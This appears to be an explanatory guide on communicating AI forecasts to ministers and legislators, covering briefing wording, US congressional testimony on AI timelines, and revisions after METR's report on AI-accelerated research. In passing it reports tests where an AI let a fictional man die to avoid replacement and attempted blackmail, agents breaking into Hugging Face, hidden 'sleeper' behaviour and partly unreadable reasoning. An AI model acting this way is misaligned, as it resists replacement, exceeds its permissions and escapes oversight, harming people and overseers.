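> We asked 12 forecasters when an AI system will pass a test by the national auditor, in which it must decide 95% of our benefit claims without human help and make no more errors than trained caseworkers. The median forecaster gave a 70% chance that a system will pass by 31 December 2029 if no government deliberately slows AI development, and 35% if one does. Nine forecasters gave between 60% and 90% on the first assumption, pointing out that AI already handles simple claims well and that its error rate on harder ones has halved in each of the past two years. The other three gave between 15% and 25% because they expect AI to keep failing on claims that involve missing documents,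 family disputes or fraud, which make up about a tenth of the total. All 12 have forecast AI progress before, and none works for a company that sells AI to the department. Of the events to which they gave about a 70% chance, 66% happened, so we have not adjusted their answers. We have moderate confidence in this forecast, because the department keeps good records of past errors but nobody has tested AI on a representative sample of the hardest claims. A trial that ends next March will do that, and we will then ask the forecasters again. If AI makes twice as many errors as caseworkers in the trial, we expect the median to fall to about 50%. The forecast covers only the test, not whether the public would accept AI decisions, whether the courts would allow them, or how long installation would take. Our past computer projects have taken about two years from approval to full use.

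Even the shortest briefing has to include the event, the date, the probability, the condition and the degree of disagreement. The easiest way to keep them is to write them first and then add whatever else fits.

> The median forecaster sees a 70% chance that AI will pass the national auditor's test by 31 December 2029, if no government deliberately slows AI development. To pass, AI must decide 95% of benefit claims without help and make no more errors than caseworkers. Nine of the 12 forecasters gave 60% to 90%. The other three gave 15% to 25%, because they expect AI to keep failing on the hardest claims. Our confidence is moderate, since nobody has tested AI properly on those claims. A trial ending next March could lower the median to about 50%. Once AI passes, installing a system would probably take another two years.

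Here is a bad cut of the same length.

> We asked 12 forecasters with good records when AI will be able to handle our benefit claims. AI already handles simple claims well, and its error rate on harder ones has halved in each of the past two years. Most forecasters therefore think AI is likely to match trained caseworkers by 2029, although some are more cautious. We will know more about the hardest claims, about a tenth of the total, when a trial ends next March. We will also need to consider public opinion, the courts and the time it takes to install a new system.

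This version gives no probability or condition, though it sounds balanced and its writer could defend almost every sentence. "Likely" could mean any probability above 50%, and "more cautious" poorly describes three people who think AI will probably fail. The writer worked from the top of the original and kept whatever was interesting, which left the reasons for optimism and none of the numbers.

Shortening both versions again makes the difference clearer. The good one becomes, "If no government slows AI development, the median forecaster sees a 70% chance that AI will pass the auditor's test on benefit claims by the end of 2029, but three of the 12 forecasters put the chance at 25% or less," while the bad one becomes, "Forecasters expect AI to match caseworkers by 2029."

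| What must survive | Good sentence | Bad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI passes the auditor's test | AI "matches" caseworkers in some way |
| Date | End of 2029 | "By 2029", which could mean before the year begins |
| Probability | 70% | "Expect" |
| Condition | No government slows AI development | Missing |
| Disagreement | Three of 12 at 25% or less | Missing |

The good sentence has 41 words to the bad one's eight, and takes perhaps ten seconds longer to read. It still leaves out a lot, including the March trial, the moderate confidence and the two years for installation. If there is room for a second sentence, the adviser should find out what the decision is and add whichever of these could change it.

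### Starting from the decision

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told a conference at Harvard in June 2026 that researchers often start with the literature but should start with "questions that policymakers actually care about" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). To find those questions, Fischhoff suggests that the adviser first ask decision-makers to describe the decision in their own words and expand on whatever they raise. The adviser then brings up issues that the experts had expected to hear about but had not, to learn whether the decision-makers overlooked them or the experts were wrong about what matters.

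Suppose the adviser does this with the minister in charge of benefits, who wants to know whether she can close the caseworkers' training scheme this year. As in the earlier example, closing it would save $10 million if AI is doing the casework by the end of 2029 and cost $40 million in emergency hiring if it isn't, so closing it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%. The 70% forecast was about passing a test, and a system that passed in late 2029 wouldn't be in use until about 2031. The adviser therefore asks the forecasters for the chance that AI will be installed and doing the casework by the end of 2029. The median answer is 30%, and nobody goes above 50%. Because every answer is well below 80%, the disagreement that took up about a quarter of the 100-word version hardly matters for this decision.

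Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who spoke on the same panel as Karger, said that in disaster management the bad thing is going to happen, and success means that 4,000 people die rather than 100,000. An official with that outlook may have little use for a more precise probability of an AI-enabled cyberattack on hospitals. A forecast of how many hospitals would still be working a week later, with and without backup systems, would help more.

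Scientists and officials often misjudge what the other side needs. For *From scientific models to decisions* (2025), Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues interviewed 17 scientists and 15 decision-makers who deal with natural hazards in New Zealand. The scientists mostly worried about data and models, and wanted officials to account for the limits of both. The decision-makers wanted to know what the uncertainty meant for the choice in front of them. One scientist said there was "no way" to pass on all the uncertainty in a model. Another warned that officials don't like distributions and prefer scenarios.

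The decision-makers differed over how useful numbers were. One recalled pressing a scientist for a figure such as 40% or 80%. Another recalled scientists saying after an earthquake that it had a 40% chance of recurring, or that it was a once-in-40-years event, and said this meant nothing without an advanced mathematics degree. The wording may also have been a problem, because a 40% chance is unclear without a time period, and a once-in-40-years event has only about a 2.5% chance of happening in any one year. A third, who had received flood maps from a model that left out the sea walls, said a number wouldn't have been especially useful and would rather have known what the model was based on.

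These groups were small and recruited through personal contacts in one country, and none of the interviews was about AI. Still, the interviews suggest asking each minister which form is most useful instead of assuming that all of them want a percentage, or that none do. They also suggest that the most valuable caveat is often a plain statement of what the forecast leaves out. For AI, that might be the time it takes to install a system, or the chance that a court forbids its use.

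### When the minister only wants a recommendation

Many people who brief ministers and chief executives would object that this approach misjudges the reader. Leaders have many decisions to make and employ advisers so that they don't have to think about probabilities. On this view, the right briefing is "Keep the training scheme", and the adviser should deal with the 70%, the condition and the three doubters.

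The objection is partly right. The decision-makers whom Dhungana and colleagues interviewed often expected scientists to turn complex uncertainties into clear recommendations, and it is fine for a briefing to put its recommendation first. But some of the same people also wanted to know why the scientists had chosen a particular model and what it left out, so that they could judge the recommendation.

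A recommendation also depends on costs, which can change when the forecast doesn't. If an agency offered to supply temporary caseworkers for $3 million instead of $40 million, closing the scheme would make sense at any chance above 3/13, or 23%. The forecast would still be 30%, but the right decision would now be to close. A minister who had heard only "Keep the training scheme", without the threshold, wouldn't know that the agency's offer mattered.

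The minister must also answer for the decision. Kayyem said she wanted AI tools to take her "up to the point of decision" and no further, with a human responsible after that. The same is true of advice from people. If the scheme closes and AI isn't ready, Parliament will ask the minister what she knew, and her adviser's assurance will be a poor answer.

So the adviser can give the recommendation first and the reason straight after it:

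> We recommend keeping the training scheme for now. Closing it would save money only if the chance that AI is doing the casework by the end of 2029 were above 80%. If no government slows AI development, the median forecaster puts that chance at 30%, and none of the 12 forecasters puts it above 50%.

This takes about 20 seconds to read aloud. A minister who really wants only the recommendation can stop after the first sentence.

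### Testing the message

Writers are bad judges of whether their own briefings are clear. Fischhoff notes that people exaggerate how much of what they know goes without saying, and that readers of a written message can't ask questions. He advises experts to at least show a message to a few non-experts who resemble the intended audience and ask them to paraphrase it. Explaining that this tests the message, not the reader, helps keep people from just repeating the words back.

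Readers can also misunderstand what event a probability refers to. Fischhoff gives the example of American rain forecasts. People have a good feeling for what 70% means, but many don't know that it is the chance of measurable rain at the weather station, rather than the share of the day or the area that will be wet. A reader of the AI forecast could similarly repeat "70%" correctly but think it means that AI will handle 70% of the claims.

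An adviser can make the test more systematic by counting mistakes. Five colleagues from other teams read the one-sentence version, put it away, and write down what might happen, by when, how likely it is, on what condition, and how far the forecasters agree. That gives 25 answers to mark. Suppose that eight are wrong. Three people think AI will be *in use* by the end of 2029, two have turned the 70% into a share of claims, and three have forgotten the condition. The adviser might then rewrite the sentence like this:

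> The median forecast is a 7-in-10 chance that an AI system will be good enough to process benefit claims by the end of 2029, though not yet in use. Three of the 12 forecasters put the chance at 25% or less. All 12 assumed that no government slows AI development.

The next test needs five new people, because the first five now know what the sentence is supposed to mean. The new version could easily cause new mistakes. For instance, "good enough" is vaguer than "pass the auditor's test", and some readers may take it to mean perfect.

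Five readers are enough to find the common misunderstandings. If one reader in three would make a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of the five makes it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. For a mistake that only one reader in ten would make, the chance is 41%, so a briefing for hundreds of legislators needs more test readers than a note to one minister. If the forecast is confidential, the testers can be cleared staff who haven't worked on it.

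One of the testers should be whoever will shorten the briefing next, such as the minister's private secretary. The adviser can ask that person to cut it to a single sentence during the test. If the result leaves out the condition or the three doubters, the adviser can still move them closer to the number.

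## Testifying to legislators about AI timelines and catastrophic risk

A witness at a legislative hearing has to explain a forecast aloud, in limited time, to people who may restate it a few minutes later. A written briefing, by contrast, can go through several drafts. Witnesses have presented AI forecasts at hearings since 2023, mostly in the US Congress. Readers can use the transcripts to trace a date or probability from the prepared testimony into the questioning.

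### How a hearing works

In Congress, a committee's chair picks most of the witnesses, and the minority party can usually invite at least one. Invitations sometimes come late. On Wednesday 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, and its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had declined to attend. OpenAI told reporters that it received the invitation the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

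Each witness submits a written statement, which can be long. The committee publishes it, as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee did on its hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026). The witness then speaks for about five minutes, roughly 750 words. Members take turns asking questions, and each member's five to seven minutes includes the witness's answers. A witness who runs out of time can answer in writing "for the record".

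The full distribution therefore belongs in the written statement, and witnesses can present one or two figures from it in their oral testimony. They can use their written answers after the hearing to add whatever the questions left no time for, but by then the news stories have appeared.

British parliamentary committees invite written evidence from anyone, then call some of the contributors to testify, usually without an opening statement. So the first thing a witness says about a forecast may be an answer to a badly worded question.

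Legislators also hear forecasts in less formal settings. The Senate held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023 and published the participants' written statements, but not what they said. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private one-hour briefing for senators with Geoffrey Hinton and two others in September 2026. People may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders can't check those forecasts later.

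### What witnesses forecast

The table lists six forecasts from congressional hearings. The 2023 entries come from one official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), and the 2025 entry comes from another, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

| Witness | Event | Chance or phrase | Date | Basis given | Caveat in the spoken version |
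|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, July 2023 | AI can fill in all the missing steps for a large biological attack | "Substantial risk" | In 2 to 3 years | A six-month study with biosecurity experts, and extrapolation | Today's tools do this "incompletely and unreliably" |
| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI | "Could be" | Within "a few years or decades" | Surprise at systems like ChatGPT | The width of the range |
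| William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, September 2024 | AGI | "Plausible" | In as little as three years | A new model's jump in programming contests | Significant gaps remained |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2025 | AI like "a country of geniuses in a data center" | "Could be buildable" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | Only "could" and "I believe" |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research, September 2026 | Fully automated AI researchers | Could happen | Within two years | Fast gains on AI research tasks | Only "could" |
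| Daniel Kokotajlo, September 2026 | AI automates the whole AI research process | About 50% | End of 2028 | AI already writes almost all the code at leading companies | "Unclear", "personally", "guess" |

Only Kokotajlo gave a percentage. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he first told senators that it was unclear when the companies would succeed, then said, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028." This wording suits a five-minute talk because it gives a date with the probability and is clearly a guess rather than a measurement. Six weeks after the testimony, his team moved its forecast earlier.

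The 50% forecast needed a condition, though, such as "if Congress does nothing." In the same talk, Kokotajlo asked the government to intervene and suggested cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research from around half to, for example, 10%. If senators took his advice, the forecast would no longer apply.

Amodei gave the most useful account of where his forecast came from, because a senator could have asked to see the study or asked what "straightforward extrapolation" meant. Clark's talk gave listeners no similar basis for questions, although his written testimony expanded on his policy recommendations.

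Other witnesses described the danger without giving a date or a probability. At the first big Senate hearing on AI, in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the AI scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said the technology could cause significant harm to the world and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, mainly wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

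When Bengio quoted Altman's line to the same subcommittee ten weeks later, he gave the wording as "terribly wrong". Altman's own position also changed, from proposing a licensing agency in 2023 to saying in 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", according to a comparison reproduced in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* by the blogger thezvi. Altman had never given senators a probability, so they couldn't tell whether he now thought the risk was smaller or had only changed his mind about licences.

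### What members repeated and asked next

Legislators tend to shorten timelines when they repeat them. Before Amodei spoke in July 2023, Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, said that "a number of you" put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Amodei then said two to three years. Later, on superhuman AI, Blumenthal told all three witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away." He thought it was perhaps just a couple of years away. But Bengio's range had included decades, and the third witness, Stuart Russell, had said only that many researchers saw AGI "on the horizon".

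Clark gave the House committee an earlier and more certain forecast under questioning than in his opening statement. He first said that very powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". After less than an hour of questions, Representative Darin LaHood asked him whether there was a middle ground on state AI laws, and Clark replied, "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive." He had replaced "could" with "expect", dropped early 2027, and gone from saying that companies might be able to build the technology to saying that it would arrive. LaHood gave up the rest of his time without a follow-up question.

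A few minutes later Clark told Representative Seth Moulton that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years", which could mean 2034. Moulton hoped the remark would inform his colleagues' votes that week. Clark presumably didn't mean to mislead anyone, but people drop their qualifiers when they answer questions without notes. Witnesses therefore have a reason to rehearse their forecast word for word and keep it on a card.

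Yes-or-no questions leave even less room for conditions. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi described an experiment in which Anthropic's AI let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced, and asked Clark to confirm it. When Clark began to explain that the company puts its models in extreme, artificial situations, Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes," and Clark replied, "Correct."

A plain admission of uncertainty did no better. Moulton asked Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, which limits on AI an international agreement should include. Mahnken said the world was far from any agreement because nobody knew how AI would unfold. When Moulton cut in to say that time was short, "so if you don't have an answer", Mahnken replied, "I wish I did."

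Some members made a forecast more alarming when they restated it. At the same hearing, Mark Beall, who lobbies on AI policy, said that superintelligence could come "in the next several years" and that people might lose control of it. Representative Jill Tokuda then told him that his testimony made clear it is one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now", as quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Another member, Nathaniel Moran, asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research, which was closer to a question a forecaster could answer. The blogger thezvi praised him for asking it in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

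Journalists also drop conditions and hedges. In his March 2025 Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company announced, in the next few years, a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. He offered this as a scenario and wrote that AGI "might enable" the sudden emergence of a "wonder weapon". But the Washington Times (2025) reported that his employer, RAND, was warning lawmakers to prepare for the sudden emergence of "wonder weapons". Kokotajlo told senators that *if* companies automate AI research, they will have swarms of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the one in a recent attack. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported that the companies' reliance on AI-written code "will eventually produce" such swarms.

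After hearing the forecasts in September 2026, several senators raised the subject of China. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Joni Ernst as saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so heavily would let AI agents operate unchecked. Neither senator disputed the forecast date. A witness who recommends a slowdown should expect to be asked whether China would slow down too, and should either prepare a separate forecast of China's response or admit to not having one.

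### Panels that agree and panels that don't

The three witnesses in July 2023 were all worried about advanced AI, which made it easy for Blumenthal to say "all of you agree". According to LaCasse, the September 2026 panel also mostly agreed that AI systems would outgrow their developers' control. Agreement on a panel is weak evidence of agreement among experts, because the chair chose the panel. Hawley was about to introduce a bill to make AI companies liable for their agents' attacks, and witnesses who feared such attacks helped his case. Even with a one-sided panel, he said he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction.

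Sceptics often testify to other committees. In June 2026 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the Senate Banking Committee about the risks the industry poses to the economy and the public. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she argued that these risks exist "whether or not there is an AI bubble". A senator on the Banking Committee and one on Hawley's subcommittee could easily form different ideas of what worries AI experts, although West's economic concerns and Kokotajlo's fear of losing control of AI could both be justified.

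Her "whether or not" is worth copying. With it, she told senators they didn't need to resolve the forecast before considering her argument. A witness worried about catastrophe could similarly say that Congress should require incident reports whether automated AI research arrives in 2028 or 2038.

Putting opponents on one panel brings out disagreement, but usually about policy. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson asked Clark whether attention to safety would slow America down. Clark saw no trade-off so far and compared safety features to airbags, which helped to sell cars. When Johnson asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could reduce speed, Mahnken said, "Absolutely." These two questions made the dispute clear to members. Mahnken had opened by calling AI's development "difficult, if not impossible, to predict". That conflicts with Clark's prediction of "End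 of 2026" at least as sharply, but the disagreement was harder to notice because the two remarks came far apart.

*House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a hearing on 2 December 2026 with a similar split. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted compulsory testing of the most powerful models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wanted agencies to use existing laws, and said recent attacks by AI agents "trace back to human decisions". The two disagreed about who should be responsible, and both could have accepted the same forecast.

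At that hearing Representative Eric Burlison asked how well a regulation that takes two or three years to develop would fit a technology that will look entirely different by then. At that pace, a rule begun now would be ready between December 2028 and December 2029. Kokotajlo forecasts an even chance that AI research will be automated by about December 2028. Members could take this as a reason to hurry or as a reason not to bother, so a witness should say which kinds of rule would still work after AI research is automated.

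The Senate's December 2023 forum had the widest range of views on catastrophe. The participants included Bengio, Russell and Andrew Ng, an AI scientist who worried that lawmakers would stifle innovation in the name of safety. The House of Lords committee that investigated large language models in 2023 also took evidence from people who disagreed. In its February 2024 report, it judged that existential risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. On the UK government's likelihood scale, "highly likely" would leave a 10% to 20% chance of an existential disaster by 2034, though the peers presumably meant a much smaller one.

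A committee that wants to compare forecasts could ask every witness the same two or three questions in writing before the hearing and print the answers side by side. This would take the staff an afternoon, and members could then use their five minutes of questioning to ask about the differences.

### How the dated forecasts have fared

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. He forecast a risk that AI would become capable of helping with every step, so the absence of a known large-scale attack doesn't prove him wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to people trying to make such weapons. That is consistent with his warning, but it is his own company's judgement, and it doesn't show that AI can fill in *all* the missing pieces. His forecast also can't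 be scored, because "substantial risk" doesn't specify a probability.

Blumenthal's "couple of years" for superhuman AI ended in about July 2025. By then, no AI matched people in every relevant dimension, which is how Russell defined AGI at the hearing. Anyone who remembers Blumenthal's figure as the experts' forecast will think Bengio was wrong, but Bengio's range hasn't been tested yet.

The date Clark forecast is now close. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) lists evidence that makes his forecast look much better than many people would have guessed in 2025, including OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Claude also leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The phrase Clark wrote beforehand, "a country of geniuses", fairly describes some of this. His answer under questioning, that "truly transformative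 technology" would arrive by the end of 2026, is harder to defend, because Claude still doesn't lead most of that research and development, and large effects on employment and output have yet to appear.

The Lords' three years end in February 2027 and Saunders's in September 2027. The two forecasts from September 2026 have about two years left.

### Answering "just give me a number"

A witness who has a number should give it. A witness who refuses risks being treated as Mahnken was, or having the member supply a number instead, as Blumenthal did. Witnesses who have published an estimate have even less reason to refuse, because staff can find it and read it out, as they evidently did with Altman's old statement.

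In writing, the condition is safer at the start of the sentence. Aloud, a member who has just demanded a number may take an opening "if" as a dodge and interrupt, so the number should come first, with the event, the date and the condition in the same breath. For the invented forecast that AI will do X, the witness could say:

> There's about a 50% chance that AI does X by the end of 2030, if nobody deliberately slows development. It's just as likely to happen later or never. If your bill takes effect in two years, the relevant figure is the 26% chance that it happens by the end of 2028. I'll send the full table for the record.

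This takes about 25 seconds of a five-minute round. If the member interrupts after the first sentence, the essentials are already in the transcript.

Extinction is harder, because a personal estimate can sound like a scientific result. It is better to give the spread first:

> Experts' estimates run from well under 1% to above 10%. Mine is 5% by 2100, but that's a judgement, and you shouldn't base a law on it alone. I'd want companies to report serious incidents even if the risk were 0.5%.

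A witness asked for a forecast can sometimes cite something that has already happened. Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," said Hobbhahn, explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and that people couldn't fully understand. The answer was short enough to quote and came with evidence. But someone who heard only "minus 12 months" could think that AI systems in general had become unreadable, which is more alarming than one model's reasoning being partly unreadable.

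*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) similarly stressed what people have "actually observed from AI systems". Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that around 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Senators can check such figures, which don't depend on anyone's timeline, but the figures can't show how likely a catastrophe is. METR and Chilson both say that companies deliberately lowered their safeguards for some of these tests, so the incidents may overstate how often agents would escape in ordinary use.

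A witness who answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question should include the condition in the same answer. Clark could have told Krishnamoorthi, "Yes, in an artificial test that we designed to provoke it." Reassurances should be qualified too. Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should worry about an AI that had tried to blackmail an engineer in an experiment, and Clark told him, "You shouldn't be worried," because American companies research such behaviour and publish the results. But research doesn't guarantee a solution, and after a further answer about hidden "sleeper" behaviour in AI, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. A more accurate answer would have been, "It hasn't happened outside tests, and we don't yet know how to rule it out."

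If a member restates the forecast wrongly, the witness should correct it in the next answer, even if the next question is about something else. The correction can be one sentence, such as "Senator, my range runs from a few years to decades." If the chair has already moved on, the witness can put the correction in the written answers and send a copy to any reporter who has quoted the wrong version.

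## Telling decision-makers that the forecast has changed

Legislators sometimes correctly quote a forecast that the forecaster has since changed. Six weeks after Daniel Kokotajlo told senators he saw an even chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2028, he and his colleagues published an earlier date. Forecasters have to revise when the evidence changes, but an official who has just briefed a minister on 2028 may never hear about the new date, or may conclude from the change that the forecasters are guessing.

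### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes forecast dates from named forecasters several times a year. The table shows its main revisions. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. A "superhuman AI researcher" comes later, when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

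| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Other forecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) | 2028 | Later in the 2020s or early 2030s |
| Turn of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Lifland: early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
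| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which explained that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still the year he considered most likely, and because "it would be annoying to change".

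In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. This was in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

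By April the dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons, which is good practice. METR had improved its measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and newly tested models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo had also changed his judgement of what an automated coder would need to do. He had previously thought it would need to handle tasks that take people three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. An official who sees only "mid-2028" can't tell how much of the change came from new data and how much from the lower requirement.

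The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August made a smaller change to the dates, but it also clarified that the forecasts would from then on assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The group had not previously said clearly whether its dates allowed for government slowdowns, so the April and August dates may not be strictly comparable.

In the November revision, Kokotajlo moved from giving the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028 to thinking it likely a year sooner. The change is easy to miss because his August date of "November 2027" was for the automated coder, while his November date of "in 2027" was for the superhuman AI researcher. His colleagues moved further, since his dates had been the earliest. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume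 no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The main cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain this, and it tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

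The doubling is a rough figure. The team's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions also cover the team's reasons for attributing the faster pace to AI, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the team and hadn't seen the unredacted report. An adviser who passes on the 80% should therefore tell the minister that accepting it partly requires trusting METR.

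Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. In the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The result also directly challenged the assumption that had helped push the dates back the previous December. Because the group had published that assumption at the time, readers could see which part of its thinking had failed.

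When a measurement contradicts a model this badly, the model, the measurement, or both may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7, and that a METR-style investigation would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. After seeing that report, the forecaster should raise the chance to (0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 25%. That is about six times the original chance, but the speed-up is still more likely to be below 1.7.

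These numbers are invented, and the forecasters had other reasons to believe the high figure. For one, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that about six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for a model had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. Lifland and colleagues also tried several methods. The runs of their model that matched the 1.7 gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group warned at the top of the post that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, and it hadn't worked out why its August model had failed.

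### Whether people are revising too quickly

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that they are. The essay also revises Tadepalli's own view, since he had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings.

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main explanation, but Tadepalli argues that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. One model of AI research suggests that if Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

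He also doubts the informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli now calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, which he finds absurd. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically answered that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which he calculates implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever help the older model already gave.

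His most useful argument for a minister is that METR studied only AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress will then stall for lack of data from other kinds of work. METR's report has no evidence on whether it will. An adviser should therefore present the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast for all white-collar work as two separate revisions, and explain that the second has much weaker support.

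Tadepalli is less careful when he summarizes the other side. He writes that the AI Futures Project predicts superintelligence in 2027, but a 35–65% chance is close to even odds.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position in between. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he thinks anyone who changed their mind because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the companies were already describing the same acceleration. He advises making plans that work whether or not AI arrives in 2027. This is sensible advice for a government, which can follow it without deciding who is right about the 1.7.

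### Old revisions in the news

On 12 October 2026, the news article *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented Kokotajlo's January revision as his current view. He had moved his dates earlier twice since January, and 12 days before the article appeared, he had told senators his forecast for automated AI research was the end of 2028. An official who read the article would have got both the date and the direction of his latest revisions wrong.

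Voss also mixed up the milestones, giving 2034 first as Kokotajlo's date for AGI and then as his date for superintelligence. The article also compares the year he had earlier considered most likely with a newer median, the mistake the AI Futures Project had already complained about.

A month later, the reported forecast moved in the opposite direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published in Defense One, which covers the American military, had a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" gives the early end of a forecast but no probability. A defence official who had read both headlines would have seen the experts' forecast move from 2034 to 2027 in five weeks, although Kokotajlo's actual dates had moved by a year or two.

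Forecasters can't stop websites from repeating old numbers, but they can include a date with each number. "Kokotajlo's January 2026 median" is harder to present as new in October than "Kokotajlo's median". Forecasters should also update their own pages. The AI 2027 website added a link to AI 2040, but its link to "our latest forecasts" still led to a set dated 26 January.

### How much movement is reasonable

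A minister who has seen a forecast change four times may ask whether the forecaster is any good. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a test based on the idea that new evidence should, on average, make a forecaster more certain. A forecaster who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

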